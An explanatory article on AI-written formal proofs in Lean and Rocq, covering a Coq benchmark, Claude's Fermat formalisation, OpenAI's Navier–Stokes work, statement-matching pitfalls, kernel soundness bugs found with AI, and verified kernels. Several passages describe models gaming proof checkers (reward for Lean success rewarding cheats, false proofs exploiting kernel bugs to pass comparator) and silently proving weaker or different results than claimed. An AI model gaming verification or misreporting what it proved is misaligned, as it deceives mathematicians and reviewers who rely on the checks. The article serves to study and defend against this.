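In the pilot study *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) tested models without the feedback loop. They gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the same 100 theorems from 12 real projects in Coq, now called Rocq. Each model saw the part of the source file before the theorem and had one attempt at the proof, with no error messages.

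To count as a success, a proof had to compile in its original project, leave nothing unproved, use no forbidden assumptions and pass a separate run of Coq's kernel. The researchers also scanned each answer for commands that would let a model cheat, such as one that declares a new axiom.

| Model | Parameters | Proofs accepted out of 100 | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12 | Mismatches with the project's libraries or notation |
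| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 8 | Mismatches with the project's libraries or notation |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 16 billion | 1 | 93 syntax errors |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 0 | 98 answers cut off |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0 | 59 answers cut off, 41 syntax errors |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 0 | 60 syntax errors, 28 answers cut off, 9 empty answers |

In all, Coq accepted 21 of 600 attempts, or 3.5 percent, and these proved 15 different theorems. Three of Coq's standard tactics, run one after another, proved seven theorems, four of which the models also proved. No model proved any of the 23 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

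These rates are weak evidence of how well the models reason. Ryan and colleagues capped each answer at 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Qwen's answers averaged 4,070 tokens, and nearly all were cut off at the limit. Many of the other failures were syntax errors that an error message might have helped a model correct. The models were also far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026.

The study does show that failed attempts do little harm when a kernel checks the proofs. All 600 attempts together used about 1.1 GPU-hours, and the 579 failures do not make the 21 accepted proofs less reliable.

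### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a project to formalise a proof in Lean, funded until 2029. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof that Claude had written in 11 days.

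The proof has 13 million lines, including about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate, so Claude produced about 14 lines a second, day and night. Before AI systems could do this work, people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. That formalisation took 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

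Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel and used about six billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove one statement by assuming several others, which were added to the tree for other agents to prove. People wrote the one-line statement at the top of the tree and occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

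An agent could not prove a false statement, but it could waste days trying, so agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* prints some of these reviews. About an hour and a half before the whole proof was complete, one agent realised, after another objected, that it had wrongly approved a lemma. It had assumed that if multiplying *f* and *g* by *r* gives the same result, then *f* equals *g*. That fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The lemma concerned more abstract objects, but the step failed for the same reason.

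At 10:01 pm on 17 August, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One agent told the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. If two statements relied on each other, both could pass this check although neither had been proved.

The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The team then replayed the proof through Lean's kernel and a slightly modified version of the independent checker nanoda, and both accepted it.

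These checks establish less about the intermediate theorems. Claude proved several famous results, such as Ribet's theorem, only in the special cases the argument needed, and according to the documentation, these should not be cited as the general theorems. This does not weaken the final result, because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof's length of 13 million lines is also not a measure of how much mathematics it contains. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project.

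Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the only new reason the result gave mathematicians to believe the theorem was a much more thorough check. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do but nothing about mathematics.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 papers

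On 8 September 2026, four days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI published a proof of a new theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem on these equations asks for a proof of any one of four statements. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code that accompanies the paper, contains proofs of two of them. According to both, a fluid can start smoothly, under a smooth outside force, but have no smooth flow that continues for all time. One concerns a fluid filling all of space, where the flow must also have bounded energy, and the other concerns a flow that repeats in every direction.

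OpenAI released the Lean proof at the same time as the readable one, which would have been impractical until recently. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate by Barendregt and Wiedijk that formalising one page of a textbook takes about a week of work.

In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow writes that Lean now serves as a time stamp, which lets mathematicians claim a theorem before they have written a proper explanation. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, announced three results on the same day as OpenAI but held back a fourth because its Lean verification hadn't finished.

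In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three of them because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. The post sets out questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a paper's theorem. Buzzard stresses that for many of the 722 papers, nobody has yet answered all of these questions, though he has no reason to expect bad news.

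### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Buzzard's first question is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. He gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. In Lean the natural numbers include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are zero and *n* is 3, both sides are zero, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but still compiles the statement because a definition of a statement only has to make grammatical sense.

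If a mistake in formalizing a theorem makes the statement false, every attempt to prove it will fail, which can alert people to the error. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is harder to spot. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean tries to exclude zero but types *a* < 0 instead of *a* > 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement is vacuously true and a model can prove it in one line. The kernel will accept the proof, and anyone who looks only at the theorem's name will think that Lean has confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

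One published attempt to state a famous problem contained both kinds of mistake. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warns that a simple toy model can satisfy its statement that a quantum theory exists, so proving that statement would fall far short of solving the problem. Until September 2026, the definition also included a contradictory condition, which no theory could meet.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but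 a reader who sees a paper with accepted Lean code could easily assume that it does. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI released the collection before some of the formalisations were complete.

A Lean expert can usually compare two short statements quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Most of these lines don't affect what the statement means, but about 5,600 lines of definitions do. Many of them describe the sporadic groups, which fit none of the infinite families on the list. When Buzzard wrote his post,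 he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does rule out many mistakes, even though this reasoning sounds circular. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left out one of the sporadic groups, that group would be a counterexample, and no proof could exist. The proof gives less protection against a definition that is too broad. If an entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and a kernel would still accept its proof, so only somebody who reads the definitions can rule out this mistake.

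A second, independently written formal statement can help catch mistakes in the first. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* contains Lean versions of all four alternatives in the Millennium problem, written before OpenAI announced its proof. A proof that OpenAI's versions imply DeepMind's corresponding versions would rule out any mistake that only OpenAI had made, but not a misunderstanding that both shared.

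### Checking the axioms and fixing the statement in advance

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. His own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof. He declined to comment on the proof's correctness until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. A large proof can therefore be published and still be hard for most people to check.

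A file can compile without establishing its theorem, because it could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom. An *axiom audit*, which prints the axioms a theorem depends on, catches this.

The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks beside the theorem in the editor | Catches mistakes and gaps in the proof of that theorem |
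| Axiom audit | Catches extra axioms, and gaps in earlier results that the proof uses |
| The program lean4checker | Catches theorems that code has slipped into Lean's records without a kernel check |
| The program comparator | Catches code that changes how Lean interprets the statement, or that interferes with the checking itself |

The manual counts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious", so they need the stricter checks. The model need not intend to deceive anyone. A system that rewards a model whenever Lean reports success also rewards it for getting Lean to report success without a proof.

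Before comparator runs, someone the user trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, then runs Lean's kernel on an exported copy outside the sandbox. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the theorem is exactly the one in the trusted file, so a model can't pass by proving an easier theorem with the same name.

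For Fermat's Last Theorem, the trusted file relied only on Mathlib, whose definitions of whole numbers and powers many people have read and used. A reviewer needed to understand only one line of Lean to know what the 13 million lines had proved. Comparator would work as well on the classification of finite simple groups, but someone would first have to write or check thousands of lines of definitions. The program compares one formal statement with another, so it can't check whether the trusted file expresses what people meant.

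### When the paper and the code prove things differently

An accepted proof can establish the right theorem and still leave the published argument unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this complaint in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, where they distinguish two tasks called autoformalisation. In the first, a person supplies a formal statement and wants any valid proof of it. In the second, a person wants a faithful translation of a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments. The loop of proposing and checking proofs tests success only at the first task.

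They show the difference with a small example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. In a faulty proof of this, they factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and stated that both factors are non-negative. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but the argument they had submitted was wrong.

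This matters to people who use formalisation to test an argument. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends formalising a proof you are unsure of to see whether it breaks. His example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team spent December 2020 to July 2022 checking a proof at the request of the mathematician Peter Scholze. People who formalise by hand are likely to notice a step that doesn't work. A model that only has to produce an accepted proof may work around the step without reporting it.

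Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation whose solution, the output, depends on a given function, the input. The lemma limits the size of the output's first *m* derivatives, which measure how sharply the output varies, in terms of the input's first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code proves less because it needs the input's first *m* + 5 derivatives.

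The reason is a difference in method. Both arguments split the input into waves with frequencies *k*, where *k* is a pair of whole numbers, and then add up the contributions to the output:

1. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of the input makes the wave at frequency *k* shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|<sup>*m*+4</sup>.
2. Taking *m* derivatives of the output multiplies each wave by up to about |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>, which leaves 1/|*k*|⁴.
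3. Solving the equation can multiply it by up to about |*k*| more, which leaves 1/|*k*|³.
4. The number of frequencies of size about |*k*| grows in proportion to |*k*|, so together they contribute about 1/|*k*|². These contributions have a finite sum.

Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, as the paper says. The Lean proof assumes a fifth because it uses an existing result that requires terms shrinking like 1/|*k*|⁴. The lemma concerns functions that have derivatives of every order, so the fifth is always available, and this weaker version was enough for the final theorem. The paper's stronger claim also looks right, but the support for it comes from the short argument above, since the kernel checked only the weaker version.

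In the second example, the Lean code proves a different bound from the one in the paper. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region using one measure of the velocity. The Lean bound also involves how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper cites a theorem from another book for its bound, while the Lean proof uses a simpler theorem from the same family, which introduces the extra term. A human author can cite a result without proving it, but a Lean prover has to find the result in a library or prove it, so it has a reason to take a different route.

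None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They say the written proof still needs ordinary peer review because the Lean code doesn't check it line by line. That review matters to anyone who wants to learn from the argument or reuse one of its lemmas. Someone who only needs to know that the equations can break down under an outside force can rely on the Lean proof.

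Authors could close part of the gap by writing a formal statement of every numbered lemma before a model starts on the proofs. If the trusted file gave Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4, a proof of the lemma with *m* + 5 would fail the comparison. The model could still prove each lemma in its own way, but the results that other mathematicians are most likely to cite would match the code.

### Can a machine guarantee a faithful translation?

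Translating whole books has gone less well than proving single theorems. In May 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had formalised a large part of 26 textbooks in about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users who examined it were much less impressed. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry section were the ones Mathlib already contained. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to test whether the translations were faithful.

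Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI can be perfect at this task. Their proof starts from a textbook that lists polynomials and chooses one, *p*. The textbook defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and states that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists. Suppose the polynomial is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. The equation then always has a solution, *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so neither *N* nor *r* exists. Lean accepts a translation anyway. Its standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so *r* is 1 and the equation becomes 4 = 4. A faithful translator would have reported that the textbook's definition was faulty.

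To do that every time, the translator would have to decide whether *N* exists for any polynomial the textbook might choose. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a theorem that links this problem to computer programs. A later, sharper form of the theorem gives, for any program, a polynomial with nine unknowns such that the equation for *n* has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. So *N* exists for that polynomial exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

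Turing showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide in every case whether a given program stops on a given input. The translator's task is harder. Even with a hypothetical device that answered every such question, a translator who asked about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on would never finish if the program stopped on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues prove, for polynomials with nine or more unknowns, that no other method using the device would work either. More complicated definitions produce problems that remain unsolvable even with stronger devices, so Bastounis and colleagues describe faithful autoformalisation as harder than any computational problem.

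The theorem is less alarming than that description suggests. It rules out a translator that handles every possible text, always gives an answer and is never wrong, a standard that no human translator meets either. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I can't tell", which Bastounis and colleagues say a trustworthy system would have to do. A translator could also add the missing condition, "if *N* exists, then…", to the formal statement. This takes no special insight and shows the reader exactly what the textbook left unproved. Careful authors prove that a number exists before they name it, and a translator can require that proof.

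The theorem is therefore weak evidence of how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary mathematics. The Meta textbooks and the Navier–Stokes lemmas are better evidence, though neither gives a general error rate. The example with *N* still matters in practice, because Lean assigns default values in other places too. It defines 1/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 3 − 5 as 0. A reviewer has to check that a formal statement isn't true only because of one of these conventions.

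A translation from one formal language to another can be formally proved faithful. Gross (2026) announced a Lean translation of 1,276 theorem statements from a Rocq textbook in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, together with proofs that the two versions match in structure. The translation used about 60,000 lines of Lean, and the matching used about 720,000 lines of Rocq. Such proofs are possible because both languages have exact rules for what a sentence means. English has no such rules, so a person still has to judge whether a formal statement captures what a mathematician wrote, and this is harder to judge for everyday arguments.

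## What if the kernel itself is wrong?

Comparing statements and auditing axioms help only if the kernel rejects invalid proofs. A kernel with a soundness bug can accept a proof of a false statement, which can then be used to prove every other statement.

### One false theorem proves everything

Suppose a bug lets a kernel accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone can then prove any statement at all, such as "4 is prime":

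1. 2 + 2 = 5. (accepted because of the bug)
2. 2 + 2 = 5, or 4 is prime. (from 1, because "P or Q" follows from P)
3. 2 + 2 is not 5. (by ordinary calculation)
4. 4 is prime. (from 2 and 3, by the rule for "or")

Only line 1 is faulty. The same four lines would prove the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation. Lean has a built-in statement, `False`, which should have no proof and from which everything follows, so people who hunt for soundness bugs try to prove it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) distinguishes this from deriving `False` from contradictory assumptions, which requires no bug. An axiom audit lists any contradictory axioms, but it shows nothing unusual when a proof exploits a kernel bug, because such a proof needs no extra axiom.

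Theorems accepted by a kernel with a soundness bug may still be true, but acceptance alone doesn't show that they are, because any of their proofs might depend on the bug. The danger is greatest while nobody knows about the bug. Once somebody has repaired the kernel, users can run their old proofs through it again, and any proof that never used the bug will pass.

### Models that look for soundness bugs

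According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, including arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types and a built-in way to read the fields of a record. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. Rocq has had such bugs periodically, which Carneiro attributes to the many interacting features in its kernel.

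Carneiro lists three defences: testing, writing a second kernel independently, and proving the kernel correct. He expects least from testing, because soundness bugs tend to be errors the developer never thought of and so never wrote a test for.

AI models can search for kernel bugs. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of `False` using hints from experts. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in Lean's independent kernels. The hints were unequal, so these counts are a poor measure of how much safer Lean was. A bug in an independent kernel does little harm unless the official kernel has a bug too, because people normally run both.

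On 22 July, after the clean result for Lean's official kernel, its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checked definitions and theorems for variables that no longer referred to anything, but it omitted this check for another kind of declaration. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug did not affect comparator, which exports a proof and checks it separately. Three days later, somebody published a false proof that could get past comparator too.

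### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that can start from any positive whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing had found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It left nothing unproved, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the stunt as part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a verified proof assistant he had co-written. He did not intend to fool mathematicians for long, and reviewers, including Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat.

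On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day.

The bug was in the step where the kernel simplifies nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees, before checking them. Some data types take an extra argument that their contents never use. The simplification dropped this argument, and because the kernel checked only the simplified version, it never checked whether the argument made sense.

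Lean's front end, which translates what users type, does check the argument, but the false proof bypassed it by using a program to send the declaration straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, and the kernel's job is to reject bad input from any source.

Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but the older version had an unrelated bug. It didn't verify the name of a record's type when a proof read one of the record's fields. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited this bug in the skipped argument, so both programs missed the error. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

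Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner thinks several people found such bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

### The August bugs

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes, which led to six fixes by 1 August. Not all were soundness bugs. For example, one affected only declarations that Lean already marks as unsafe.

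Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained those fixes and the fixes for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies five of the problems as soundness bugs or soundness issues and a sixth as a possible one. Only two of them could affect people who used comparator with Lean's kernel alone. These were Kumar's bug and one in which the kernel could fail to recognise that a declared type might turn out to be a statement rather than a type of data.

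Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Version 4.33.1 fixed the errors behind them on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on the bug hunt three days later. Two of the errors were in the kernel itself.

The first of these concerned equality. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same thing. When it returns yes, it is right, but it sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal and returns no. It could therefore find that A equals B and B equals C, yet miss that A equals C. To save time, it also stored expressions it had found to be equal in groups. Once A, B and C were in the same group, its result for A and C changed from no to yes.

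"Yes" was the correct answer, but a specially built declaration could use the change to make the kernel generate an induction rule whose statement did not match how the rule computed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), an OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of `False`. The repaired kernel stores answers only for the exact pairs it has compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect later ones. It also checks the induction rules it generates, which it previously accepted without checking.

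The other kernel error concerned the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof of "some number is even" might use 2 and another might use 4. If Lean let people extract these numbers, they could conclude that 2 = 4, because the two proofs count as equal. The kernel therefore blocks people from extracting data from proofs. But when the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a statement, it treated that thing as data instead of rejecting it, so the block did not apply. A copy of the faulty test in another file needed the same repair.

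The third error was outside the kernel, in Lean's *runtime*, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object and frees the object's memory when that count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it could overflow after a few billion uses, and the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`, even though every rule in the kernel's source code was correct.

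The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Those versions had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had still included one of the buggy versions.

All three of Selsam's routes needed deliberately constructed input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says these routes matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who compile only their own code. That is reassuring about Mathlib, which people have built from ordinary source code over many years, but less so about millions of lines that a model wrote and nobody has read.

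Some errors can mislead users without involving the kernel's rules. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long and had Lean's blue check marks beside it. It relied on a memory error in the function that extracts parts of strings, which the company had found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the error was not a kernel soundness bug, but it would have had the same effect on a user looking at the check marks.

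### Have independent kernels caught anything?

Two days after the report of the Collatz bug, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura has cited one, in which nanoda rejected a false proof that relied on an arithmetic bug from 2022. The summer's bugs provide more evidence on whether independent checkers catch such errors.

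| Error in Lean | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in nested data types | Did not have this error, but an old version accepted Kumar's proof because of another one | Had the same error |
| Mistakes found with OpenAI's help by 1 August | Caught all of them | Not reported |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Failure to recognise a statement | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the error |
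| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

Nanoda would have protected its users against most of these errors. But Selsam's models found the August bugs by searching for them, and the developers then tried the false proofs on nanoda. The bugs were not discovered through two kernels disagreeing about a proof that somebody needed. Paulson's remark may therefore still be right about how people discover errors, but it underestimates how much protection a second kernel gives, because someone deciding whether to accept an AI's proof needs only one of the kernels to reject a bad proof.

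The table also shows how two kernels can fail together. They may share code. Lean4lean is a translation of Lean's official kernel, and Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* warns that Lean4lean probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Two kernels may also run on the same faulty runtime or use the same arithmetic library. Their programmers can make the same mistake, as happened with the test for statements. In the Collatz case, a single proof exploited two unrelated errors.

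That last possibility limits what a second kernel can do against a determined prover. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent. Together they would accept one in a million. That is excellent protection against honest mistakes, but if a system made a million bad attempts, one would succeed on average, and a system that knew both programs' bugs would need far fewer. Adding kernels written in other programming languages by other authors makes a bad proof that they all accept harder to find. So does keeping the kernels up to date, which is why the public version of comparator now runs nanoda by default and its developers follow nanoda's changes daily.

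Specialists disagree about how long a false proof could go undetected. Max, who works in security and formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, have bet $256 on the question. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and take 48 hours or more to find the flaw. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count.

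Max argues that companies are training models on Lean because it can check the models' answers, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks experts will notice them quickly because they can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. A simple test would have exposed the Collatz disproof, because Lean's front end rejects its faulty declaration when it is written as ordinary source code. Thomas worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof.

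### Candle and the proof of a whole proof assistant

The third defence on Carneiro's list is to prove that the kernel works. Candle, which Kumar co-wrote, is a copy of HOL Light with such a proof. Its central theorem is that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic (Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Candle*). The theorem applies to the machine code that the processor runs, so a mistake in the compiler cannot undermine it. To prove this, the developers built Candle on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and checked the whole proof in another proof assistant, HOL4.

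The theorem covers only what Candle "exports", meaning what it sends through an output channel that the kernel controls. A program could still print "Fermat's Last Theorem is proved" as ordinary text. By default, theorems from the kernel's channel appear in the same place as other output, but CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains how users can redirect them.

Candle's users still trust HOL4, the formal descriptions of higher-order logic and of the processor, the small amount of C code that handles input and output, and the processor itself. The work took about a decade from the first published steps in 2013, even though HOL Light has only ten primitive rules. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people mainly concerned with soundness, and calls Candle "the ultimate" choice.

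### Verified kernels for Lean

Lean is harder to verify because its kernel does more. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about its code. His paper formally defines Lean's typing rules, proves some of their basic properties and verifies some representative functions of the kernel. The work exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

The largest gap in the theory was the treatment of user-defined data types, where the Collatz bug later turned up. Lean4lean also had the bug, because Carneiro had translated that part from the official kernel. De Moura says an attempt to finish the proof would have found the bug, because the proof could not go through while the check was missing. A partial proof doesn't protect the part it leaves out, and developers tend to leave the most complicated part until last.

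In October 2026 Lean's developers announced con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a finished proof. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof does not make the kernel slower for users. When con-leche checks Mathlib, it executes about 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds.

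The theorem about con-leche says that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a *model* in set theory. The model follows an earlier construction by Carneiro. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each type in Lean corresponds to a set, and each object of that type to a member of the set.
2. A statement corresponds to a set with one member if it is true, and to the empty set if it is false.
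3. A proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set.
4. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

Most of the work is showing that every check in the program respects this correspondence. If con-leche had skipped the same argument as the official kernel, it would have accepted declarations that have no model, and Claude could not have completed a correct proof.

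De Moura says the result eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel as a class of bugs. This holds for con-leche's source code, provided the theorem's assumption is true and its proof is correct.

### Set theory and large infinities

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) are not enough for Lean, which also needs infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the ordinary ways of building sets, such as collecting all the subsets of a smaller set, never reach them. Lean needs them because it has an endless series of "universes", each a type whose members are types.

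Logicians already knew that Lean is consistent if and only if this extended set theory is. That leaves open whether they prove the same theorems. For example, ZFC is consistent exactly when ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent, yet the two systems prove different theorems about whole numbers.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) rule out such a difference for a large part of mathematics. They prove that Lean and the extended set theory agree on every statement in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is one such statement. A correct Lean proof of it means the extended set theory also proves it, so a mathematician who trusts that theory has no separate reason to worry about Lean's rules.

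The result does not establish whether inaccessible cardinals exist. Someone who doubts that they do may doubt con-leche's guarantee, but the disagreement would be about a short list of axioms rather than a missing line in the kernel's code.

### Con-ron and the software underneath

A proof about con-leche's source code does not cover the compiler or the runtime, so an error like the overflowing counter could still make the running program accept a false proof. The blog kirancodes reports that a memory bug in the Lean runtime affected lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct.

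Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the new kernel, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Any remaining error in con-leche most likely comes from Lean's compiler or runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler and runtime have the same error. A user who runs both kernels is protected unless both sets of tools fail on the same proof.

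Con-ron uses the same algorithm as con-leche and relies on the same consistency proof, so a mistake in that proof could affect both. Nanoda has no correctness proof, but Chris Bailey designed its code separately, so it can catch mistakes that con-leche and con-ron share.

| Kernel | What people have proved about it | What users still trust |
|---|---|---|
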